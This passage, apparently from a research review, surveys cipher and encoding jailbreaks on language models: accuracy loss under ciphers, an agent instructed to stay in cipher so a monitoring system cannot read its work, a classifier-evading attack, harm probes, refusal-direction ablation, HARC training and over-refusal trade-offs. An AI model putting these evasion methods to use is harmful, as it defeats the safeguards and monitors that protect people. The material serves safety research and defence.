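| ProtocolQA | 6.8 | 1,297 | 30% | 4% | 0% |
| VCT Text | 7.5 | 2,054 | 32% | 12% | 6% |
| CloningScenarios | 17.2 | 15,837 | 31% | 17% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.7 | 2,226 | 39% | 17% | 6% |

Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its accuracy on every benchmark. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it often failed to decode the question, so the amount of reasoning required hardly mattered. Opus 4.6 lost more accuracy on the two benchmarks that required the most reasoning than on the others. But with maximum thinking, it lost only 6% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning mattered most. The researchers call the link between reasoning and accuracy loss suggestive, since it rests on five benchmarks that also differ in subject and length.

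CloningScenarios was the exception to the general improvement. Maximum thinking raised Opus 4.6's accuracy under attack from 62.7% to 73.2%, but it raised normal accuracy more, from 75.8% to 97.0%, so the model lost a larger share of its normal accuracy to the cipher. The benchmark's scores move in steps of about three points, which implies roughly 33 questions, so a few answers can change the result noticeably.

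Length may matter as much as reasoning. The questions in CloningScenarios are long, and many ciphers turn each letter into several tokens, so the median attack added nearly 16,000 tokens to them. Attacks that added more tokens generally caused larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across the 28 attacks (1 would mean the rankings matched perfectly). The correlation was 0.59 among ciphers alone and 0.72 among the other attacks, so it did not arise merely because ciphers are both long and difficult.

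One reason could be that a longer ciphertext gives the model more chances to make a mistake, just as a longer reply does. But the attacks that added the most text also tended to have more complicated rules and instructions, so the correlation doesn't show that length itself lowered answer quality.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether unusual text caused the loss. They measured how hard each encoded prompt was for Sonnet 4.5 to predict, token by token, and found no significant link between this difficulty and lost accuracy. This result is compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding about familiar ciphers, because a cipher that writes everything in a few obscure symbols can be very rare in pretraining data and yet produce repetitive text whose next symbol is easy to predict.

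The largest loss came from a preliminary test of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. When Zhu and colleagues gave an agent an encoded task, it decoded the instructions once and did the rest of the work in plaintext, where a monitoring system could read it. They therefore told the agent to stay in cipher throughout. They used a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without refusing, so that refusals would not affect the result. They gave it 30 open-ended biology tasks under each of nine attacks, five of which were ciphers.

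The agent scored 58.6% without an attack and lost an average of 40% of that score under attack. On single questions, the same model had lost between 8% and 15%. Morse code hardly affected the stronger models on single questions, but with it the agent lost 60.7% of its score. These results, like Guo and colleagues', suggest that working in a cipher is much harder than reading it.

The 40% figure is only a rough guide to the loss that ciphers cause. It includes four attacks that were not ciphers, one of which caused the largest loss, 75.6%. One common cipher caused a loss of only 1.7%. The agent also repeatedly reverted to plaintext, staying in cipher for between 27.5% and 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. It might have done worse if it had complied fully, though an attacker might have got better results by putting more work into adapting the attack.

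### Whether capability causes the fall

The simplest explanation for why stronger models lose less answer quality is that they are better at decoding. Zhu and colleagues checked this by examining how Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 handled GPQA Diamond. Decoding success correlated strongly with performance on the questions (r = 0.793), and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

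With a correlation of that size, differences in decoding statistically account for about 63% of the variation in performance. But Opus 4.5 is better than Haiku 4.5 at both science and ciphers, so some of the correlation would appear even if decoding had no effect. A cleaner test would compare a single model's answers to the same questions when it decoded the text perfectly and when it didn't.

Comparing Opus 4.6 with and without maximum thinking is closer to a controlled comparison because the model is the same. Maximum thinking reduced the average loss from 11.4% to 7.7%, or from 9.9% to 3.5% if CloningScenarios is excluded. The extra thinking lets the model write out the plaintext and check it before answering. Of the ten ways of asking, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking most often did best with one that had it decode the question first, while Haiku 4.5 most often did best with a plain request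 for the answer, perhaps because the weaker model could not decode accurately enough to benefit from the extra step.

Without the extra thinking, Opus 4.6 lost about as much accuracy to the cipher as Opus 4.5, and the two models had similar accuracy without the cipher. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of greater general ability from the effect of having more room to decode.

All the models came from one company, and they differ in more than strength. A newer Claude model may have seen more ciphers in training, including published examples of the attacks. This is a serious alternative explanation, because Guo and colleagues linked accuracy to familiarity. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other companies' models but did not test any. Nikolić and colleagues' Llama results don't settle whether it does, because the attacks were different and the models, all released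 in 2024, could not think at length before answering.

The multiple-choice format also makes the loss look smaller, because a model that understood nothing would still get about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. On WMDP Bio, counting only accuracy above that level raises the loss from 33% to 47% for Haiku 4.5, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. Correcting for guessing therefore widens the gap between the two models, so guessing cannot explain why the stronger model loses less.

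A more serious problem is that the model only had to choose an option in the test, and in five of the ten ways of asking, the options appeared in plaintext. A model that recovered only the gist of a question might still recognise the right answer among them. Someone who wanted a long set of instructions would need the model to produce every step, and perhaps to encode the result without serious errors. A 2% loss on multiple-choice questions therefore doesn't show that the quality of such instructions would fall by only 2%.

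Zhu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that decoding competes with reasoning for the model's limited capacity and that small errors then accumulate across steps. Better decoding is probably a large part of why stronger models lose less answer quality to ciphers. How much of the improvement comes from general ability, familiarity with the ciphers or longer thinking is still unknown.

Stronger models have appeared since these tests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) places it in a class above Opus. According to Anthropic, it can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. If stronger models still lose less answer quality under a cipher, Fable 5 would lose less than Opus 4.6 did, at least on short questions. The figures for Opus 4.6 are therefore a poor guide to the most an attacker could now get from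 a model.

### Why a safety case should not rely on worse answers

Zhu and colleagues advise developers writing safety cases for their most capable models not to rely on the argument that attacks that bypass safeguards are less dangerous because they also make the model's answers worse. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release.

The ability a model retains under attack matters more than the share it loses. Under attack, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking still scored higher on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 did without an attack. It also came within five points of Opus 4.5's normal score, or exceeded it, on every benchmark. A developer who would worry about an unprotected Opus 4.5 should be about as worried about a slightly impaired Opus 4.6.

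An average loss is also a poor guide to how much accuracy a skilled attacker would lose, because the attacker can choose the attack. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 that split up the request and disguised the reply. The model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other, relative losses of 56% and 34%. They took the difference as a warning that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

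Zhu and colleagues tested one such method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that searches for text that misleads a classifier, a separate model that screens conversations for harmful content. The attack leaves the question in plaintext, so the model has nothing to decode. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost only 2% of its accuracy under the attack. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology prompts, the attack got past Anthropic's classifier between 92% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. An attacker with the skill and resources to use it would not need to accept the losses that come with a difficult cipher.

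Ciphers did much worse on that test. One elaborate cipher got past the classifier in 52% to 92% of cases but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The classifier almost always blocked most of the other attacks, regardless of their effect on the answers. For ciphers, the classifier therefore gave more protection than the loss of accuracy did, particularly against the simple encodings that strong models read almost perfectly.

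Risk assessments should still consider answer quality, provided that someone measures it. Cunningham and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it met at least half as many of the marking criteria as a reply from a model without safeguards, so a much worse answer could still count. Anthropic's safeguards plan for models that need stronger protection against misuse describes the most concerning attacks as those that extract "detailed, accurate, and comprehensive information" across most of a subject. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks lowers the score for capability gain when an attack produces many outputs and only an expert can pick out the ones that work.

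That scale rates each attack by what it produces, which is close to what Zhu and colleagues recommend. They say a developer should assume a lower risk only after testing the particular combination of model, attack and task. The task matters because, as the agent results show, a cipher might ruin a model's work on a long project while barely affecting its answer to a short question. The developer would also need to repeat the test with each new model.

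## Whether a model that can decode a request also recognises its harm

A model must be able to decode a request before it can refuse it for its content, so the ability that makes a cipher attack possible also makes an informed refusal possible. After a small model learned to read five ciphers in a 2026 experiment, signs of harmful intent appeared in its internal activity much as they did for plaintext. A model that recognises harm may still comply, because models represent the harm of a request separately from the tendency to refuse it.

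### Three regimes

For any given cipher, a model falls into one of three regimes:

1. It cannot read the cipher. It can neither answer usefully nor refuse because of what the request asks, though it may refuse because the text looks strange.
2. It can read the cipher, but reading a harmful request does not lead it to refuse. Cipher attacks succeed here.
3. It can read the cipher, and it refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones.

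The regime depends on both the cipher and the model. GPT-4, for example, could read Base64 but not most letter shifts. As models improve, they can read more ciphers. Whether they refuse harmful requests in the newly readable ciphers depends on their safety training.

A model that cannot decode a request can look safe. Zhang and colleagues found that all four small models they tested, including Mistral-7B, refused nearly everything in two encodings the models could not read. Scoring can also make such a model look safe. SORRY-Bench decodes every reply to a cipher prompt before judging it, so a reply that isn't in the expected cipher turns into noise and counts as a failure to help. Latif and colleagues warn that a low score may therefore mean that the model could not do the task.

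The three regimes are a hypothesis. A model might learn to decode a cipher as a letter puzzle without recognising what the plaintext requests, in which case improving its decoding would not make it safer. The boundaries between the regimes may also be unclear, since Li, Sovrano and colleagues found that a model sometimes gives harmful answers to requests it can barely read.

A model that gives a harmful answer may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. Researchers examine the model's internal activations to tell which happened. "Recognise" here means only that a classifier can tell harmful requests from harmless ones using those activations.

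### Detecting harm in newly learned ciphers

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could find harmful intent in enciphered conversations. They measured its performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of harmful examples the probe catches against the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, as the flagging threshold changes.

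AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random scores would give about 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

He and colleagues trained their probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B before it had learned the ciphers. They chose five ciphers that are rare in pretraining data, some that replace letters with other symbols and others that rearrange the letters. To teach the model each cipher, they fine-tuned it on explanations of the rule and ordinary chat conversations written in the cipher. They then applied the original probes, without retraining them, to the fine-tuned model's activations.

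Across the five ciphers and four kinds of probe, AUROC ranged from 57% to 67% before the model learned the ciphers and from 96% to 99% afterwards. The researchers' headline figure is 98.85%, close to the 99.90% their own probe achieved on plaintext.

The hypothesis predicts this result. The result also suggests that the model does not build a new representation of harm for each cipher, since a probe fitted to the old activations would probably have missed a new one. Once the model could read a request in cipher, its activations apparently resembled those for the same request in plaintext closely enough for the old probe to work.

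The scores of 57% to 67% are a little above chance. The model might have been able to read a few fragments, or the harmful and harmless conversations might have differed in something a cipher leaves visible, such as length. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A probe can also have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms for practical use. A system that wrongly flags 1% of a million harmless conversations raises 10,000 false alarms. On plaintext conversations about biology, He and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 98.2% with Llama 3.1, but it scored 82.2% on a version of the measure that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. They reported only the ordinary AUROC for ciphers. All their probes also did worse on harmless prompts that mentioned dangerous biological agents, so the probes may partly be detecting an alarming topic instead of harmful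 intent.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports less encouraging results from an earlier experiment. A probe trained only on plaintext had limited success with unfamiliar ciphers, though adding a single family of ciphers to its training improved it dramatically. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. In the earlier one, the researchers had fine-tuned the model to answer harmful requests in cipher. The biology training data used by He and colleagues came from attacks that split up requests or disguised replies, so their probe may already have learned to handle some disguise.

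Neither experiment shows that a model will refuse. Li, Sovrano and colleagues' Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, largely failed to refuse harmful requests written in an encoding it had learned from harmless text. If its activations carried the same signal that He and colleagues found, the model detected the harm and still answered. A direct test would measure detection and refusal in the same model with the same cipher.

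### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Other researchers have studied the gap between recognition and refusal in plaintext. They usually look for a direction in the model's activations, which are long lists of numbers that can be treated as points in a space with many dimensions. The simplest method is a subtraction:

> direction = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

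The result is a direction in the model's activations that points from harmless requests towards harmful ones. A request's position along this direction gives it a score, and researchers can shift the activations along it to see how the model's behaviour changes.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that, at the last token of the user's request, a model's activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

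To check that harmfulness and refusal were different signals, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests and asked the model whether each could cause harm. Pushing the model's activations along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same push makes a model refuse harmless requests.

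A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that "No" is a word of refusal, so the second result might show only that the direction produces such words. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work in this shallow way. The objection doesn't affect the harmfulness result, because the push in that experiment changed the model's answer about harm.

Refusing a request also seems to depend on later computation than recognising its harm does. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, studied models that save computing power by skipping some of their layers, the successive stages that process each token. The standard Llama model gave harmful answers to 8.3% of one set of harmful requests, while a layer-skipping version did so for 41.7%. Harmful intent was already detectable in the middle layers, yet running or skipping a single later layer could change whether the final answer was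 safe.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how three kinds of disguise affect the two signals: giving the model a persona, rewording the request, and hiding the request in a programming task. The table shows the results for successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Disguise | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
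| Rewording | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
| Programming task | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |

The model gave harmful answers to the reworded requests even though the refusal signal was present, so neither signal alone determines what the model will do. With the persona and the rewording, the activations looked like those of any other harmful reply once the model had begun to write. Chua and colleagues argue that by then it was too late for the refusal signal to change the reply.

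None of the three disguises was a letter cipher. The programming task was the only one that hid both signals, and it is probably the closest to a cipher because it also changes the request so much that familiar wording disappears. But He and colleagues' model had been fine-tuned to read its ciphers fluently, and the harm in those requests was easy to detect. A cipher that a model decodes with difficulty, using a rule in the prompt, may behave more like the programming task.

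### Training the two signals to rise together

Chua and colleagues used their findings to design a training method, also called HARC, for "harmfulness and refusal coupling". It trains the model so that harmful requests activate both signals. For each harmful request, it measures how closely the activations point along each direction, on a scale from −1 to 1, and applies a penalty:

> penalty = max(0, *m* − harm score) + max(0, *m* − refusal score)

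Here *m* is the minimum score training aims for. If *m* were 0.5, a harmful request with a harm score of 0.6 and a refusal score of 0.1 would incur a penalty of 0.4, all of it from the low refusal score. For harmless requests, the penalty applies to any score above zero.

The method applies the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, so that the model can still refuse if it missed the harm in the prompt. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its behaviour on harmless requests close to the original.

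The researchers tested the result against four attacks: two that reword the request, one that uses nested fiction, and the programming disguise. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmful requests, refusals and harmless conversations. In the table, over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest requests refused. These requests superficially resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | Average attack success | Success of programming disguise | Over-refusal |
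|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama, HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama, HARC and preference training | 1.5% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen, HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, HARC and preference training | 26.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

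Ordinary fine-tuning made both models refuse more harmless requests and made the programming disguise more successful. HARC reduced average attack success by more than three-quarters without increasing refusals of harmless requests, except on a second test, where Llama's rate rose slightly, from 7.4% to 8.1%.

HARC was much less effective against the programming disguise. Chua and colleagues explain that the method strengthens an existing signal, and these prompts produced almost none. Adding preference training helped against this disguise on both models, but on Qwen it nearly doubled the average success rate across all four attacks.

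The results for a larger model are consistent with the idea that capability makes a model more vulnerable to disguised requests but also makes training against them more effective. The programming disguise originally worked on Llama 3.1 70B 68.8% of the time, about twice the rate for the 8B version. Chua and colleagues attribute such increases to the larger models' better understanding of adversarial prompts. HARC then cut the rate to 24.2%, a reduction of about 65%, compared with 17% for the smaller model. The larger model may have recognised more of the harm in the disguised requests, but the researchers did not establish this, and two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

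If a model's activations already show that an enciphered request is harmful, as He and colleagues' results suggest for well-learned ciphers, coupling the harm and refusal signals might be enough to make the model refuse. Otherwise, the model first needs training to recognise the harm in enciphered requests. An attacker who can fine-tune the model could also easily remove this protection, since about 160 harmful training examples were enough to undo HARC.

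### Human languages as a comparison

A harmful request in Korean or Yoruba, like one in cipher, means the same as its English version but takes a form that safety training may have covered less well. Languages are a useful comparison because researchers have studied them much more than ciphers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B was safer overall but complied with 56.6% in Yoruba.

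The researchers then calculated a refusal direction from English requests and removed it from the activations. If *r* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *x* is an activation, the change is

> *x*′ = *x* − (*r* · *x*) *r*

which leaves *x* with no component along *r*. Removing the English direction sharply increased harmful compliance in every language. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai worked too, bringing compliance to around 90% or more. The models therefore seem to have one mechanism for refusal that all these languages share, not a separate one for each.

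But the shared mechanism did not protect all languages equally. Wang and colleagues argue that this is because models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, so the mechanism is often not triggered. On a measure of this separation, Llama scored 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in the four other languages they compared.

However, the measure does not track refusal very well. Llama separated the groups better in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), even though it complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German, so poor separation can't be the whole reason that Yoruba is so badly protected.

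Later work disagrees about what goes wrong in languages with little training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models represent the harm but do not act on it. Aziz and colleagues' results in 23 languages support this view. A harmfulness direction derived from well-resourced languages separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well in poorly resourced languages as in English, but the refusal rate fell from 87.9% to 43.9%.

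*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), which describes those results, argues that the test was too easy. If the harmless examples look nothing like the harmful ones, a classifier can separate them by topic or wording alone. When the harmless examples closely resembled the harmful ones, AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.42 in low-resource languages and by less than 0.04 in high-resource ones. The same objection could apply to He and colleagues' cipher results, and a test using enciphered harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones would show whether it does.

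The shared refusal direction also has limits. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) tested languages such as Bashkir and Tajik and found that a direction's effect in other languages depended on how well safety training had worked in the language the direction came from. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that safety learned from well-resourced languages did not reliably transfer to other languages unless training included some text in those languages.

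The comparison between minor languages and ciphers works best for encodings such as Base64, because a model learns both from many examples in pretraining. He and colleagues also found that a probe trained only on English conversations had an AUROC of 99.66% on other languages, close to their probes' scores on learned ciphers.

It works less well for an invented cipher. A model can't learn a language's words and grammar from a short description, but a cipher preserves the plaintext exactly, and a capable model can apply its rule at once. A model can also write out the English plaintext before it answers, which puts the request back into the form that safety training covers best. On the other hand, developers could in principle add safety examples in every language, but not in every possible cipher.

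### Testing refusal and generation separately

In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) studied how models behave on encrypted text, rather than the models' activations. They asked five models to decrypt short texts, which were harmless passages, harmful instructions, or the openings of harmful replies. They scored refusing a harmful instruction separately from avoiding harmful output.

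For each model, the researchers calculated two differences:

> instruction gap = accuracy on harmless texts − accuracy on harmful instructions
>
> reply gap = accuracy on harmless texts − accuracy on harmful replies

They wanted the instruction gap to be small, because decrypting a harmful instruction is not the same as following it, and they counted a refusal to decrypt one as over-refusal. They wanted the reply gap to be large, because decrypting a harmful reply makes the model produce harmful text. A defender might be less troubled by a large instruction gap, since an attacker who sends an encrypted request needs the model to decrypt it first.

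The table gives the share of texts that each model decrypted exactly, averaged over the four ciphers that the researchers classed as easy.

| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 19% | 18% |
| Mistral Large | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The pattern roughly fits the three regimes. Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro could hardly read the ciphers and treated all three kinds of text almost alike. GPT-4o read them fairly well but made little distinction between harmful and harmless content. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read them best and distinguished most between harmful and harmless content. All five models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can read.

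Exact matches can fall because a model refuses or because it makes small errors, since one wrong letter spoils a match. Maskey and colleagues therefore also reported BLEU, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words. On a shift cipher, Claude's exact matches fell from 99% for harmless texts to 64% for harmful instructions, and its BLEU score fell by almost the same proportion, from 1.00 to 0.65. About a third of its answers to harmful instructions apparently contained little or none of the plaintext, as refusals would. GPT-4o mini's exact matches fell from 58% to 30%, but its BLEU score fell only from 0.83 to 0.75, so most of its additional failures on harmful instructions were near misses. The researchers interpret these near misses as partial suppression of harmful wording, but ordinary decoding errors could produce the same scores.

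The researchers also added Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to GPT-4o. When Llama Guard screened the encrypted input, GPT-4o still decrypted 41% of harmful instructions exactly, compared with 42% without the classifier. When Llama Guard screened GPT-4o's plaintext output instead, the figure fell to 5%, while accuracy on harmless texts stayed at about 49%.

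## Training on adversarial examples: what is learned and whether it transfers

Developers can use a few hundred examples to train a model to refuse harmful requests in one particular disguise. The model may then also refuse many harmless requests, unless its training data includes similar requests that it should answer. Researchers have measured both effects, but mostly with disguises other than ciphers.

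No published experiment appears to have trained a chat model to refuse encoded requests and then tested it on ciphers left out of that training, so it is unknown whether such training transfers. Results from other jailbreaks and from human languages are mixed.

### Building the training set

An adversarial example is a training request disguised as an attacker would disguise it, paired with the reply the model should give. For ciphers, a developer could build and use a training set in six steps:

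1. Collect harmful requests that the model already refuses in plaintext, and set some aside for testing.
2. Encode the rest with several ciphers, keeping other ciphers out of the training set entirely.
3. Pair each encoded request with a refusal.
4. Encode harmless requests with the same ciphers and pair them with helpful answers.
5. Mix in ordinary conversations, so that the model keeps its other skills.
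6. Fine-tune the model on the mixture.

The harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones. "How do I kill weeds?" contains an alarming word but deserves an answer. Under a shift of 13 it becomes

> Ubj qb V xvyy jrrqf?

and the training example pairs this text with gardening advice.

A simple program can encode requests without mistakes. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) instead used a language model to write new attack examples, including encoded ones. Many of the results were unfaithful, and one cipher example departed from the intended request. A training set with such errors would pair refusals with some requests that don't warrant them.

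### What the loss measures

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts the training replies badly:

> loss = −Σ log π(*y* | *x*)

Here *x* is a request, *y* is the reply paired with it, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to that reply. The sum covers every training example. An example adds 4.6 to the loss if the model assigns the correct refusal a probability of 1%, and 0.1 if it assigns 90%.

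The formula has no term for harm, so any rule that predicts the replies will reduce the loss. If every encoded request in the training set comes with a refusal, the model could learn to decode each request and refuse because the content is harmful, or it could learn to refuse anything encoded. Both rules fit the data perfectly, but the model will probably learn the second because ciphertext is much easier to recognise than to read.

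If half of the encoded requests in the training data are harmless and paired with answers, refusing every encoded request is wrong half the time. A model that ignores the content can do no better than refuse with probability one half. If the choice between refusing and answering is treated as a single decision, it adds log 2, or about 0.69, to that model's loss on each example. A model that reads the requests can reduce this almost to zero.

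The proportion matters too. If a fraction *h* of the encoded requests are harmful, the lowest average loss that a model can reach without reading them is

> −*h* log *h* − (1 − *h*) log(1 − *h*)

If a model can't tell harmful training examples from harmless ones, its lowest possible average loss on the choice between refusing and complying is 0.69 nats when half the examples are harmful, 0.33 when 90% are, and 0.06 when 99% are. A few harmless examples among thousands of harmful ones therefore do little to discourage blanket refusal.

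The argument also assumes that the model can read the cipher. A model that can't read it cannot tell encoded harmful requests from encoded harmless ones by their meaning. It can reduce the loss only by memorising individual examples or using an incidental clue, such as length.

Training could teach the model the cipher at the same time, but this carries a risk. Li, Sovrano and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B gave no harmful answers in their encoding until they trained it on harmless text that taught it to read the encoding. The encoded harmless examples in a safety training set could have a similar effect. If the model learns to read some ciphers without learning to refuse harmful requests written in them, the training will have made it more vulnerable to attacks that use those ciphers.

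### Evidence for including harmless requests

The best evidence for including harmless requests in training comes from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of 262,000 examples introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). It contains about 50,000 plain harmful requests, 50,000 plain harmless ones, 83,000 disguised harmful ones and 79,000 disguised harmless ones. The harmful requests come with refusals and the harmless ones with answers.

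The researchers collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations with chatbots, then had language models disguise each harmful request using two to seven of these tactics. Common tactics changed the style, format or context of a request, so the dataset is evidence about disguises in general more than about ciphers.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instruction data and different parts of WildJailbreak. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded and how often the model refused disguised harmless ones.

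| Safety data added | Success of plain harmful requests | Success of disguised harmful requests | Refusal of disguised harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only, plain and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
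| Harmful only, disguised | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

When trained without harmless examples, the model refused nearly every disguised harmful request but also more than half of the disguised harmless ones. Training on all four types of data reduced over-refusal to 1.6% and raised attack success by only 1.5 points. Training on plain examples alone gave little protection against disguised requests.

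An ordinary test of over-refusal would have missed the problem. The model trained only on harmful examples refused 10.0% of plain harmless requests from XSTest, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all four types. Its excess refusals were mostly limited to disguised requests. A model trained badly on ciphers could likewise seem normal when tested only in plaintext.

Harmless examples also helped against some attacks from outside the dataset. On a separate collection of jailbreaks written by people, attack success fell from 44.3% to 16.0% when disguised harmless requests were added to training on disguised harmful ones. The contrast may have made the model rely more on the request and less on the disguise. But on another collection, of simple jailbreak templates, the refusal rate was about 80% with or without the harmless examples.

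Adding 2,000 safety examples to Llama 2's general training data made the model noticeably safer, but it took up to 60,000 to get satisfactory responses to more than 95% of requests. Llama 2 is old, and a current model might need fewer.

### Shortcuts that remain

Including harmless examples rules out one shortcut but may leave others. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, state the condition for a shortcut formally:

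> I(φ(*x*); *z*) ≫ I(intent(*x*); *z*)

Here *z* is the label "harmless" or "attack", and φ(*x*) is a surface feature of the prompt, such as a particular word. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one variable from knowing another. If the surface feature predicts the label much better than the user's intent does, a model can fit the training data without learning about intent.

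Li, Yu and colleagues tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. These defences fine-tune a model on both harmless and malicious prompts. The researchers put two harmless exam questions into a single prompt. With a defence called StruQ, Llama 3 refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without the defence, it refused the second 4% of the time. They attribute this to the training data, where attacks tended to appear late in the prompt, so the model learned to reject whatever came later.

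A single suspicious word could also raise refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%, but other technical terms of similar length did not have this effect.

The same could happen with ciphers. If the harmful examples were longer than the harmless ones, or were the only ones that came with an explanation of the cipher, a model could refuse on that basis. Developers therefore need to use the same ciphers, instructions and range of lengths for harmful and harmless requests.

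A model can also learn a shortcut from the refusals it is trained on. If they all use the same sentence, it may learn little more than when to begin with that sentence. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in an ordinary evaluation, even if it can't correct itself after starting an unsafe answer. This could matter for ciphers, because a model may recognise the harm only after it has started decoding the request.

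### How much refusal data to add

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) measured the effect of increasing the share of refusal examples in the training data. The attack they studied puts a request in the past tense, such as "How did people bake bread?" instead of "How do I bake bread?" Trying up to 20 such rewordings of each harmful request raised attack success against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0% to 74%.

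They then fine-tuned the model on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and kept another 50 requests for testing. They used the same refusal examples each time but varied the number of ordinary conversations mixed in. The table's conversation counts are calculated from the published proportions, and over-refusal is the share of 100 borderline but harmless requests that the model refused.

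| Share of refusal examples | Ordinary conversations | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | About 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | About 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | About 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | About 900 | 0% | 61% |

Training data with 5% refusal examples was enough to stop the attack. Raising the share further nearly tripled over-refusal and brought no clear benefit, since 2% of the 50 test requests is a single request. With only 2% refusal examples, the model still complied with about a quarter of the requests but refused few harmless ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that Llama 3 8B did worse on both measures, with 27% attack success and 19% over-refusal. They expect that more data could improve the trade-off.

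The training set did not need specially written harmless questions about the past, because ordinary conversations presumably contain plenty of them. Those conversations contain very few harmless requests in cipher, so if a developer trained a model to refuse cipher attacks in the same way, the rule "refuse anything encoded" would fit almost all of the data, however many ordinary conversations the developer added.

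The experiment shows that the model learned to refuse new requests written in a cipher it had seen in training, but not whether the training also helped against other ciphers.

### Transfer between kinds of attack

Early attempts at training against a particular attack often left models open to others. R2D2, which was trained against automatically generated attack strings, was the most vulnerable of the eight models in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's main comparison. Changing the tense of requests raised attack success on R2D2 from 23% to 98%. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, but for each request, at least one of the other attacks they tested succeeded.

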